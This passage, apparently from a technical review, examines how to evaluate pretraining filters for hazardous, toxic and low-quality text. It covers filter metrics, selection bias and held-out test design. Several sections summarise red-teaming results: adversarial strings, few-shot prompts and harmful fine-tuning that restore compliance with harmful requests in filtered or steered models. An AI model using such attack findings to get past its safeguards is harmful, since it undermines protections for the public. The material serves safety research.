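Neither explanation accounts for the slight rise, because removing less text can eliminate a filter's effect but can't reverse it. Chance is the most likely cause, although the documents that replaced the removed ones could also have contributed. The baseline scored 8.7 points above guessing, so a 5 percent rise in the chance-corrected score would be about 0.4 points. That is less than the standard error of the difference between two models, which is about 1 point from the limited number of questions alone if the models' answers are independent. Chance is a weaker explanation for the lack of a reduction, because the fine-tuned classifier alone lowered the score by 2.9 points at the threshold the team highlighted.

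The ranking of the two classifiers is also uncertain. If each made as many misses as false alarms on a balanced test set, one misclassified about 4 percent of the documents and the other about 6 percent. With 500 test documents, a number assumed here for illustration, the difference would be only about one and a half standard errors.

Labelling a few hundred real documents on which the two classifiers disagreed would help distinguish between these explanations. The team read samples of flagged documents and found the hazardous content they expected, but reading only flagged documents can't show what a classifier missed.

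### Six classifiers that removed the same amount

Rathi and Radford compared six token classifiers and controlled for the amount of text removed. Each classifier was a stage in the development of their final one.

| Classifier | F1 on test tokens |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, a general model with 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
| A 65-million-parameter model trained on educational web pages | 0.834 |
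| Two 61-million-parameter models that read in opposite directions | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with medical papers as half of its training text | 0.877 |
| The same design at 113 million parameters | 0.885 |
| The same design at 224 million parameters (final) | 0.894 |

They set each classifier's threshold to remove exactly 20 percent of the tokens, then trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters on each filtered dataset. For each series, they plotted medical loss against non-medical loss and measured the area under the curve relative to the baseline's. A larger area means the filter kept out more medical knowledge without slowing other learning much. Classifiers with a higher AUROC generally produced a larger area.

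Comparing filters that remove the same amount of text is fair because their precision and recall rise and fall together. Suppose that 15 percent of tokens are medical and every filter removes 20 percent of tokens. A filter with 60 percent precision has a recall of 0.60 × 20 / 15, or 80 percent, and one with 70 percent precision has a recall of 93 percent. The more precise filter misses a third as much medical text and removes less harmless text. If the filters remove different amounts, one can have better precision and the other better recall, and the choice between them depends on which error matters more.

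This is the best direct evidence that accuracy on labelled text predicts a filter's effect, but the experiment's design made the two likely to agree. The F1 scores and the medical loss test relied on the same labelling method, so a classifier that matched the labels more closely would remove more of the kind of token that the loss test counted. All six classifiers also learned from the same labelled text, so their mistakes were probably more alike than those of a keyword list and a prompted model.

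### What each error costs

In Rathi and Radford's test with randomly flipped decisions, the classifier agreed with the labels on 89 percent of tokens before any flipping. After they flipped a share r of its decisions, the error rate was

error rate = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r = 0.11 + 0.78r.

Flipping 5 percent of decisions raised the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent. The compute slowdown on medical text followed a power law in the error rate, so even a small increase made the filter much less effective when the error rate was low, but further errors made less difference once the filter was already poor.

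The amount of hazardous text left after filtering helps explain this shape. A two-point gain in recall halves that amount when recall rises from 96 to 98 percent, but reduces it by only 4 percent when recall rises from 50 to 52 percent.

Random flips may not imitate a real classifier well. They let through a little text on every medical topic, while a real classifier may miss almost all the text on one topic and catch the rest. At the same error rate, the real classifier could leave a model with full knowledge of the topic it missed.

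Flipping decisions also creates both misses and false alarms. Shilov and colleagues studied misses alone, using their set of children's stories in English and Spanish. The Spanish stories were machine translations of the English ones, so the team knew the correct label for every story. They left a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, as if the filter had missed them, and filtered out the rest. The trained model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through. A language may be an extreme case, because almost any Spanish story teaches common words and grammar, while a particular laboratory method may appear in very few documents.

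At the other extreme, the filter that missed half of its target in Roland and colleagues' test left a compute ratio of 0.85 on the forget domains. General text probably raised this ratio. The missed text alone might have given a ratio nearer 0.5, because the baseline had trained on half of its specialised text about halfway through training. In a separate test, a 200-million-parameter model trained on none of the forget-domain text still had a ratio of 0.61.

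The missing labels seem to have helped the model on general text, where the half-labelled filter had a ratio of 0.99, compared with 0.92 for a fully labelled one. The team suggests that the model also learned things from the specialised text that were useful elsewhere.

How much an error matters also depends on how developers use the labels. With the same labels missing, Roland and colleagues' modular method reached a ratio of 0.60 on the forget domains. They think a module that has specialised in a subject absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

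Glarou and Jaggi used their classifier to choose both which medical text to filter out and which text to use for suppression, a method that trains the model to predict medical text badly. A false alarm can do more damage under suppression, because training then works against the model's knowledge of harmless text, whereas filtering only withholds that text.

### Filters that F1 puts in the wrong order

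The half-labelled filter removed only text from the forget domains, so its precision was 100 percent. Its recall was 50 percent, which gives an F1 of 0.67 (2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5). O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a lower F1 on its test documents but a much larger effect.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 | Effect on the forget domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-labelled filter | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | Model matched the baseline at 85% of its training |
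| Blocklist | 44% | 98% | 0.61 | Model lost about two thirds of the baseline's margin over chance |

The two experiments used different subjects, model sizes and tests, so the comparison is rough. But the difference in effect is large, and it tracks recall rather than F1.

O'Brien and colleagues' other filters suggest that precision matters little for the hazard score as long as recall stays high. They trained a model for each combination of their blocklist and their two-stage filter across the two phases of training. The hazard score here is the average accuracy on the robust subset and the cloze questions, and chance is 25 percent on both. The general score averages four tests of knowledge and language ability.

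| Main phase | Annealing phase | Hazard score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 31.0% | 56.2% |

The two-stage filter should have higher precision than the blocklist, but the four filtered models' hazard scores are within 1.1 points of each other, a spread that random variation could easily produce. All four models lost between 59 and 67 percent of the baseline's margin over chance.

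Precision seems to have mattered more for general ability. The two models with two-stage filtering in the annealing phase averaged 1.75 points higher on the general tests than the two with the blocklist in that phase. Without LAMBADA, the last-word test with the puzzling results, the lead shrinks to 0.7 points. Shilov and colleagues cite the blocklist's 44 percent precision as an example of the problem with low-compute filters, but its false alarms lowered scores on these tests only slightly.

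All of these filters removed text aggressively, so the comparison can't show how quickly the hazard score would rise if recall fell. Another model that O'Brien and colleagues released could help answer this. Its two-stage filter used a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105 and removed only 0.94 percent of documents in the main phase, so its recall is probably lower. They left this model out of their comparison, but anyone can download it and run the same tests.

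Setting a filter's threshold to maximize F1 can also let too much hazardous data through. Suppose 10 percent of tokens are hazardous and a developer compares two thresholds for the same classifier.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens removed | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 90% | 25% |
| Recall | 90% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Share of hazardous tokens left | 10% | 1% |
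| Share of harmless tokens removed | 1% | 33% |

The low threshold leaves a tenth as much hazardous text, but the high one has a much better F1 score. Which is better depends on how much losing a third of the harmless text reduces the model's ability. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, stricter thresholds came closer to the ideal trade-off as the models grew, although these thresholds reduced ability in every domain.

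From this, they conclude that even a bad classifier can make an effective filter if the developer sets the threshold for very high recall and trains a large enough model. But they varied the threshold only on their best classifier. A bad classifier would have to remove much more harmless text to reach the same recall, so the model might need to be far larger to make up for the loss.

### Scores on tokens and documents

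Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 than their token classifier (0.941 against 0.894), but the token classifier was the better filter. The document classifier's F1 doesn't reflect harmless tokens inside flagged documents or medical tokens outside them.

The document filter's score doesn't reflect how many harmless tokens the filter removes. The filter flagged 18 percent of documents, and about half the tokens in them were medical, so its precision on tokens was about 50 percent. If documents are of equal length, the medical tokens it removed made up about 9 percent of all tokens, and the harmless ones made up about another 9 percent.

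A similar calculation gives an upper bound on token recall. In about 37 percent of documents, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The filter flagged 18 percent of documents, so at least 19 percent passed despite being more than a tenth medical. The medical tokens in those documents made up at least 1.9 percent of all tokens. Recall was therefore at most 9 / (9 + 1.9), or 83 percent, and F1 was at most 0.62.

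This estimate mixes the classifier's labels with those of the sparse autoencoder, and the token classifier's score of 0.894 comes from a different sample of text. Even so, the document filter, which seemed to score higher, scores much lower than the token classifier when both are scored by token. A perfect document classifier would have the same problem, because it would still have to keep or remove whole documents.

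### When the two kinds of metric agree

The experiments that compared filters within a single study differ in how fairly they did so.

| What varied | Same amount removed | Same unit scored | Test text like the training text | Did the better score mean a better filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier added as a second step | Not reported | Yes | No | No |
| Six token classifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Generally |
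| Token or document classifier | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Blocklist or two-stage filter | No | Yes | Partly | No clear difference |

The comparison of six token classifiers is the only one that met all three conditions, and the only one in which a better score generally meant a better filter. So few experiments can't show that each condition is necessary, but there are good reasons for all of them.

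The amount of data a filter removes can matter more than the accuracy of its classifier. Suppose that each classifier's scores for hazardous and harmless documents follow two bell curves of equal width. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 that removes 0.5 percent of harmless documents catches about 76 percent of the hazardous ones. A less accurate classifier, with an AUROC of 0.97, catches about 90 percent if its threshold is low enough to remove 8 percent of harmless documents.

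The difference in accuracy also has to be large enough to affect the trained models more than chance does. A gap of 0.02 in F1 may have little effect when both scores are around 0.95, unless it comes from recall. At that level, two more points of recall can catch a large part of the hazardous text that would otherwise get through.

Finally, the labels have to mark the text that gives a model the ability being tested. Medical labels closely match a test that measures loss on medical text, especially when the same method produced both. The match is looser for a real hazard, where the labels may mark papers on dangerous topics while the test covers facts that also appear in ordinary textbooks. None of these studies ranked several classifiers on labelled samples of real training text, used each to remove the same amount of text, and then tested the trained models on questions about weapons.

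## What toxicity and quality filtering show about the two kinds of metric

Developers filtered training data for toxic language and low quality for years before they filtered it for hazards, so researchers have trained many more models to study these older filters. In several experiments, a filter that scored better on one measure scored worse on another.

### One classifier as both filter and judge

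In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a public collection of web pages. They scored every document with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They removed documents that scored above a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85, 57 and 22 percent of the collection, respectively.

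Each model then continued 100,000 prompts, 25 times each, and Perspective API scored the results. The unfiltered model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87 percent of the toxic prompts, and the filtered models did so for 63, 56 and 41 percent. The team chose Perspective API as the filter because it matched the test most closely, but using the same classifier to filter and to score also makes good results more likely. If the classifier wrongly flags some harmless kind of text, the filter removes it, the model writes less of it, and the toxicity score improves.

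Human raters partly confirmed the results. At least three people judged each of 300 continuations per model, and their average ratings fell along with the automatic scores. But with the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 were false alarms. Precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer, as it does for rare hazards, so automatic scores become less informative as the filter improves.

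The false alarms were also concentrated on certain subjects. The automatic test flagged some of the most strictly filtered model's continuations as toxic, and about 30 percent of those contained the word "gay". When the team prompted this model with tweets, the test found toxic continuations for 22 percent of prompts in African-American English and 14 percent of those in a dialect associated with white Americans, but human raters found no clear difference between the two groups.

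The side effects depended heavily on the threshold. The strictest filter raised the loss on the most toxic documents by 0.90 and on the least toxic by 0.17, and it lowered accuracy on LAMBADA from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. The mildest filter raised the two losses by 0.54 and 0.03, which is 60 percent of the strictest filter's effect on the most toxic documents and less than a fifth of its effect on the least toxic.

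Welbl and colleagues also proved that loss can miss a large change in what a system writes. Suppose a filter on a model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. For a text of n tokens, the filter can raise the loss per token by at most

increase in loss = −(1/n) × ln ε.

If the filter rejects 99 percent of texts on one subject, ε is 0.01. The subject nearly disappears from the output, but the loss on a 500-token text rises by at most 0.009.

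### Less toxic output and weaker recognition of toxicity

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. They tested how often the models wrote toxic text, and fine-tuned them to recognise toxic text and to answer questions on unrelated subjects. The table shows how much the results changed, in percent, when C4 was filtered with the Perspective API rather than left unfiltered. The last row is for an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

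| Threshold | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Inverse | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Stricter filters reduced toxic output but also made the models worse at recognising it. A company that wants a polite chatbot would choose a different filter in this table than a company that wants a model to moderate a forum.

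The loss of data may explain some of the fall in question answering, since the team did not replace what it removed. The inverse filter is a partial control, because scores rose even though it removed 8 percent of the data. The smaller changes could be due to chance, since the paper's two sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one of the recognition tests.

The team also tried filtering with a list of bad words, which kept 78.6 percent of the data and reduced toxic output by 25.6 percent. Filtering with Perspective API reduced it by 35 percent at a threshold that kept slightly less data. But the team also used Perspective API to score the output, which gave it an advantage over the word list.

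The same threshold can remove very different amounts of text. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24 percent of the data in Longpre and colleagues' copy of C4, but only 0.6 percent of documents in Welbl and colleagues' copy scored that high. The main reason is probably that Welbl and colleagues' copy already excluded pages containing listed bad words, while the other copy still included them.

### Toxic training text that made models easier to steer

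Both teams mainly studied models before any safety training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic training text might help once developers apply safety training. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They trained two models per mixture, with different seeds.

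They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering and direct preference optimization (DPO). Steering finds directions in a model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activity away from toxicity as the model writes. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the loss on general text and the toxicity on one set of prompts, scored from 0 to 100 by Perspective API.

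| Method | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on clean data was less toxic than the model trained on 4chan when none of these methods was used, but more toxic when any of them was. A developer who tested only the untreated models would have picked the wrong data for a product that uses steering or DPO.

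The team's explanation is that a model needs to have learned a concept well before anyone can suppress it precisely. They measured how far a feature i overlaps with other features as

entanglement = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features j,

where each v is the direction of a feature in the model's internal activity, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature shares nothing with any other, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny artificial model, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as the team added more examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and steering against it will damage them too.

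The losses in the table fit this account. Getting toxicity below 20 took strong steering in the clean model, which raised its loss by 0.28, and only weak steering in the other model, which raised its loss by 0.03. But steered models became more toxic again when the team added more than 10 percent 4chan text.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. The team searched for strings of text that would make strongly steered models comply with 200 harmful requests. The attack succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the one trained with 4chan data. That difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance.

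### Safer documents and a less safe model

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar problem with a broader filter. They graded web text from 0 (safe) to 5 using two classifiers and kept the higher grade, to miss as little unsafe text as possible. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data and taught them all to refuse harmful requests.

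At first, nearly all attacks failed on every model. The team then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, and attacked them again. The model trained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, and the one trained only on text graded 0 complied with 43.8 percent. The two models averaged 42.8 and 42.7 percent on nine standard benchmarks, so the usual tests of the retain domain would not have revealed the difference in compliance.

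The 5-point rise may be chance, but adding text had a much larger effect than removing it. Compliance fell to 33.6 percent when the team added moderately unsafe text rewritten to explain its risks. Adding dialogues in which a speaker refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0 percent. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also improved models' behaviour by adding synthetic data, without a clear need to filter the rest.

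O'Brien and colleagues retested two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. They measured compliance with 250 harmful requests under several attacks. After fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. The filtered model was much more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which show the model several harmful requests with compliant answers before making a new request. Circuit breaking protected both models better than filtering did.

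### Knowledge and behavioural tendencies

These results seem to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' own experiments, in which filtering out biology gave lasting protection. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against behavioural tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with a harmful request. A model can learn a particular laboratory method only from the few documents that describe it, but it can pick up rudeness, which requires no special facts, from ordinary text or from a few examples in a prompt.

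This would explain why few-shot prompts worked so well on the filtered model. A few examples can show a model how to behave, but they can't supply a missing fact unless they contain it. The explanation also fits the toxicity studies, where filters removed knowledge about toxicity that models could have used to recognise and avoid it.

The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the studies differed in model size and tests as well as in what they filtered. The toxicity and safety experiments used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while O'Brien and colleagues' biology models had 6.9 billion. A direct test would filter both toxic text and hazardous biology from the same collection, then attack the resulting models in the same ways.

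### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford examined a related worry, that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse medical questions and to follow other instructions normally, then tested them on new examples of both.

The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused medical questions about twice as often as the baseline, but did not refuse other instructions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the baseline. The document-filtered model refused harmless instructions almost as often as medical questions, so it had learned the distinction poorly.

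Rathi and Radford think the model with hidden tokens learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In support of this, a simple classifier fitted to the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one fitted to the baseline's. It did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed. Separating familiar from unfamiliar words wouldn't help a model recognize toxic text, which mostly uses ordinary words in a hostile way.

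The result supports part of O'Brien and colleagues' explanation, since a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. But the document-filtered model also lacked medical knowledge, so missing knowledge alone doesn't make refusals easier to teach. This may be because document filtering leaves many medical words in the remaining text, which makes it harder for the model to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, as did Chen and colleagues, so developers who use their approach should check whether their models refuse too many harmless requests.

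The team pretrained only one model per method, though they repeated the refusal training with three seeds. They also tested the models only with ordinary questions, so the result doesn't show whether the models would still refuse under attack.

### How developers train and judge quality filters

A quality filter keeps the best documents instead of removing the worst. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes how developers train a classifier to distinguish a small reference set of good documents from a large pool of ordinary ones, rank the pool by the classifier's score, and keep a chosen share from the top. The reference set for GPT-3 included Wikipedia and books.

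Developers can test such a classifier on labelled documents. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared three classifiers for Arabic text by accuracy and F1, and found that one did poorly on a subset of web-crawl text. But the labels usually record where a document came from, not whether it would improve a model. *MiniCPM4* (2025) proposes that text which improves a trained model should also make good examples for training the classifier.

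Longpre and colleagues tested the quality classifier Google had used for its PaLM model. The classifier favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. The mildest filter kept 91 percent of the data and improved question answering by 2.5 percent on average, while the strictest kept 46 percent and improved it by 0.7 percent. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites an earlier finding that aggressive quality filtering can make models worse on many tasks because the classifier's objective is a poor proxy for what helps the models.

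The classifier's quality scores did not predict which subjects would benefit from filtering. The classifier ranked academic and biomedical text among the lowest in quality, yet the mildest filter improved the model's performance on questions in those fields by more than 6 percent. It ranked books among the highest, but every version of the filter lowered performance on questions about books. The filters also increased toxic output by 7 to 11 percent, which question-answering tests alone would not have shown.

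*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* explains part of the mismatch. The classifier favours documents in the reference set that are unlike the pool, so in effect it filters the reference set too. An ideal classifier's score rises with the ratio

share of the reference set / share of the pool

for each kind of document. Suppose encyclopedia-style articles make up 20 percent of the reference set and 10 percent of the pool, while worked exam answers make up 1 percent and 0.01 percent. The ratios are 2 and 100, so the filter will choose exam answers first, although they are rare in the reference set. A model trained on the selected text may do better on exams without predicting the reference set as a whole any better.

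The best quality filter can also change with model size and compute, as Mohri and colleagues found.

### What carries over to hazard filters

A hazard classifier can miss the same content as a test, as Perspective API did. Its false alarms may also cluster on certain subjects, which an average over the whole retain domain can hide. The steering results are a reason to test hazard-filtered models both before and after safety training, because the ranking of two models can reverse.

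However, developers use quality filters to raise test scores and hazard filters to lower scores on tests of hazardous capability. General damage to the model also lowers scores, so it makes a quality filter look bad but can make a hazard filter look effective. Only a hazard filter therefore needs a retain test or a matched-removal control to rule out general damage.

Hazardous text is also much rarer than the text these older filters removed. The strictest toxicity filters discarded 39 percent of the data in one study and 78 percent in the other, while O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed less than 10 percent of documents. The loss of general ability under the toxicity filters is therefore weak evidence of how much a narrow hazard filter would reduce it. Similarly, the benefit of adding 10 percent toxic text is not evidence that a developer should keep papers on biological weapons.

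Finally, hazard tests can use questions with known answers, whereas people differ over what is toxic. Welbl and colleagues' raters reached an agreement of only about 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Experts can check the answer to a question about a virus against published research, but such questions measure only a model's knowledge. A model that has lost the knowledge may still try to comply with a dangerous request, so developers have to measure its willingness to help separately.

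## When a filter is fitted to the questions that score it

The questions in a hazard test cover a small sample of a much larger field of dangerous knowledge, so a model's low score is useful only if it reflects the whole field. The score can mislead if developers build the filter from the same material as the questions, because the filter can remove the tested facts and miss equally dangerous ones. It can also mislead if they try many filters on the same questions and keep the one that does best, because part of its lead will be luck.

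### Building the filter from the test's own material

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team builds its filter from a collection of papers that resembles a quarter of the hazardous text in the training data. The filter removes 98 percent of that quarter but only 60 percent of the rest, so its overall recall is 0.25 × 98 + 0.75 × 60, or about 70 percent. If all the test questions come from the same collection, the trained model's score will reflect the 2 percent the filter missed there, not the 30 percent it missed overall.

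Chen and colleagues scored their classifiers on model-written answers to WMDP questions, then used WMDP again to measure the trained models' hazardous knowledge. They used MMLU's chemistry and biology questions in the same two ways for harmless knowledge. Li and colleagues intended WMDP for unlearning methods that have no access to its questions, because they wanted methods that could remove a whole field of knowledge after seeing limited examples of it.

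The overlap probably did little to improve Chen and colleagues' reported result. They say they used the model-written answers to score classifiers, not to train them. If the overlap had mattered much, the classifier that was best at recognising answers to WMDP questions should also have made the best filter, but adding it made the filter worse. They also read flagged documents, which is a limited check that doesn't depend on WMDP.

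O'Brien and colleagues' filter and tests shared much more material. The team took the blocklist's terms, the classifier's expert-labelled hazardous examples, and the 1,000 abstracts behind their additional test from one collection of 24,453 hazardous papers, which includes the sources of WMDP questions. If the team drew the abstracts at random, about 620 of them came from the 15,231 papers that also supplied blocklist terms. The additional test has new questions, but it can't show whether the filter works on hazards outside the collection.

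The blocklist is only weakly connected to any single question, though. WMDP originally had 1,520 biology questions, so even if each came from a different paper, those papers would make up only about 6 percent of the collection. Most blocklist terms probably come from papers that no question is based on. The filter is fitted more to the areas of biology that Li and colleagues chose than to the answers.

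O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the filter depend less on these papers. They used rewritten papers and labelled web documents to give the classifier more varied examples, but neither could add a new hazardous topic to the blocklist. They also tuned the classifier only a little, to reduce the risk of overfitting, or fitting it so closely to its examples that it does worse on new ones.

In one experiment, the shared source made the test harder for the filter. The team fine-tuned the filtered models on the same collection, including the papers the test questions were based on, to find out how long the protection would last. Other papers on biological threats would probably have raised the WMDP score less, so the models' resistance to this training is stronger evidence of lasting protection.

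### When a shared definition is legitimate

A filter and its test need some overlap in subject matter. A filter for dangerous virology should lower the trained model's scores on questions about dangerous virology, and questions about an unrelated hazard would not show whether it works. The result is misleading only if the filter is fitted so closely to the test questions that scores would fall less on new questions written to the same definition.

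Rathi and Radford defined medicine mostly by the topics in their three sets of medical questions, which came from Indian entrance exams, the US licensing exam and six medical subjects in MMLU. They concentrated on information useful in a clinic. Their filter therefore covers much the same topics as the tests, but the labels for its classifier came from a sparse autoencoder and a language model, not from the exam questions. For their main results, they chose the threshold by F1 on held-out web text rather than by exam scores.

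Their loss test is less independent of the filter because it used the same labelling method. It also used text from PubMed, bioRxiv and arXiv, which supplied some of the classifier's training papers.

HealthSearchQA's questions come from the public, so its results are better evidence that the filter affects more than exam performance. Another check would be to separately score the US licensing exam's questions on topics that Rathi and Radford left out of their definition, such as psychiatry and pregnancy. This would show whether the filter removed medical knowledge outside its definition.

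### Choosing the best of many filters

Luck affects the result when developers use the same questions to choose a filter and to report how well it works. Suppose ten filters are equally good, and each trained model's score has a standard error of 1.6 points, the error that comes from having only 868 questions in WMDP's robust subset. Some models will score too low by chance, and a developer who wants the lowest hazard score will pick one of them. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chosen filter will on average look better than it is by

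expected bias = standard error × m(k),

where k is the number of filters and m(k) is the average of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten filters, m(k) is 1.54, so the bias is 1.6 × 1.54, or about 2.5 points.

| Filters tried | m(k) | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.0 points |
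| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 points |

The first few filters add most of the bias. Going from ten to a hundred adds only another 1.5 points.

In practice, the errors are partly shared because all the models answer the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises every score, which doesn't help one filter beat another. If half the variance of the errors is shared, the bias for ten filters falls to 1.6 × √0.5 × 1.54, or about 1.7 points, though differences between seeds increase it again.

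Real filters also differ in quality, so the winner usually deserves some of its lead. If the filters' true effects have a standard deviation of t and the errors have a standard deviation of s, and both follow normal distributions, the best estimate is

true lead over the average filter = observed lead × t² / (t² + s²).

When t and s are equal, about half of the observed lead is real.

O'Brien and colleagues compared four filtered models, and the best beat the average on the robust subset by about 1.3 points. If the four filters were equally good, luck alone would be expected to produce a slightly larger lead, 1.6 points. Both amounts are small compared with the models' drop from the baseline. The team also published all four models' scores, so readers can judge how much the choice of filter matters.

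Selection could matter more for Chen and colleagues, whose reported drop was only 2.9 points. They used WMDP to compare three filters at several thresholds, then reported the WMDP result for one threshold of the best filter. The standard error from the questions alone is at least 0.7 points. If the errors were independent, the best-scoring of ten equally good models would look at least 1.1 points better than it is. The bias may be smaller because the team also wanted to preserve harmless abilities and did not simply choose the lowest hazard score. But choosing a threshold where scores on harmless tasks held up can also make the side effects look smaller than they are.

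### Writing questions after the filter is fixed

Developers can avoid both problems more easily if they keep the final questions away from the people building the filter:

1. Use existing questions to compare filters and choose one.
2. Record the chosen classifier, blocklist and threshold, and make no further changes.
3. Ask writers who have not seen the filter to write new questions to the same definition, using papers that the filter's builders did not use.
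4. Test the filtered model and the baseline on the new questions once, and report the result whatever it is.

Splitting an existing test takes less work than writing a new one. A team could choose its filter with half of the 868 robust questions and report the score on the other half. The reported score would no longer benefit from choosing a filter that happened to do well on the same questions, but its standard error would rise from 1.6 to 2.3 points. A random split can also put questions based on the same paper in both halves. Researchers can't easily prevent this because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, WMDP does not identify the paper each question came from.

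O'Brien and colleagues could run a similar check on their own 1,000 questions without training another model. About 380 of the abstracts should come from papers that supplied no blocklist terms. If filtering lowered scores less on the questions from those abstracts than on the other 620, the filter would be fitted partly to its source papers. With so few questions, the comparison would detect only a large difference.

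New questions don't correct for a lucky seed. If the chosen model happened to learn less about the hazard than other runs would have, it will score low on the new questions too. This isn't a problem if the developer releases that model, but if the developer plans to use the filter in another training run, only a run with a new seed can show how much of the low score was due to the filter.

### Leaving whole topics out of the filter

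New questions on the same topics can't show whether a filter catches hazards that its builders didn't think of. Researchers can simulate that situation by holding out a topic, such as viral vectors, one of WMDP's six biology topics. They would remove papers on viral vectors from the material used to build the blocklist, train the classifier and choose the threshold. They would then filter the data, train a model and test it on the questions about viral vectors.

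The result should be compared with both the baseline and a model whose filter was built from all six topics. If the full filter lowered the score on viral vectors by 12 points and the filter built without that topic lowered it by 9, three quarters of the effect would carry over to a topic the filter was not built for.

This takes an extra training run for each held-out topic, but a team can first do a similar test on documents alone, by building the filter without the topic and measuring its recall on the papers left out. If the filter misses most of them, the team probably doesn't need to train a language model.

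The number of questions per topic also limits how precisely the test can measure a difference between models. Li and colleagues' original WMDP biology set had 345 questions on viral vectors and 152 on expanding access to dangerous pathogens. If both models score around 40 percent and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 percentage points for viral vectors and 5.6 for expanding access. The topics also share vocabulary, so a filter built from virology papers will catch many papers on viral vectors. A hazard from a different part of biology would be a harder test for the filter.

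None of the three studies reports leaving out a hazardous topic in this way, but other experiments suggest that removing one hazard is unlikely to remove knowledge of another. Maiwald and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues found that their narrow filters did little damage to neighbouring subjects, which is good for harmless subjects but would also spare hazardous ones. The classifier therefore has to recognise text about the unfamiliar hazard, and only a held-out topic can test that.

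### Using other authors, private questions and different sources

Questions written by other authors test whether the result depends on one group's view of the hazard. In the additional test by O'Brien and colleagues, a language model wrote the questions instead of human experts, but it drew on the same source papers. A more independent test would use both a different author and different papers.

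The same classifier can also both filter the training data and score the trained model's output, as happened with Perspective API. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *No Safe Dose*, a study of image generators. They used one safety classifier to find unsafe training images but four to score the images that the trained models produced, and they required all four to rank the models in the same order.

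Which images counted as unsafe depended heavily on the classifier. The main filter's classifier flagged 1.2 percent of the training images, and a model trained without them still produced unsafe images for 16.6 percent of the test prompts, most of which were designed to elicit such images. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 14.7 percent of the pool, the rate fell to 13.6 percent. This suggests that the main filter had missed some images that contributed to unsafe output. But the test prompts covered the same nine categories of harm as the filter, so the experiment doesn't show how a filter would handle harms outside those categories.

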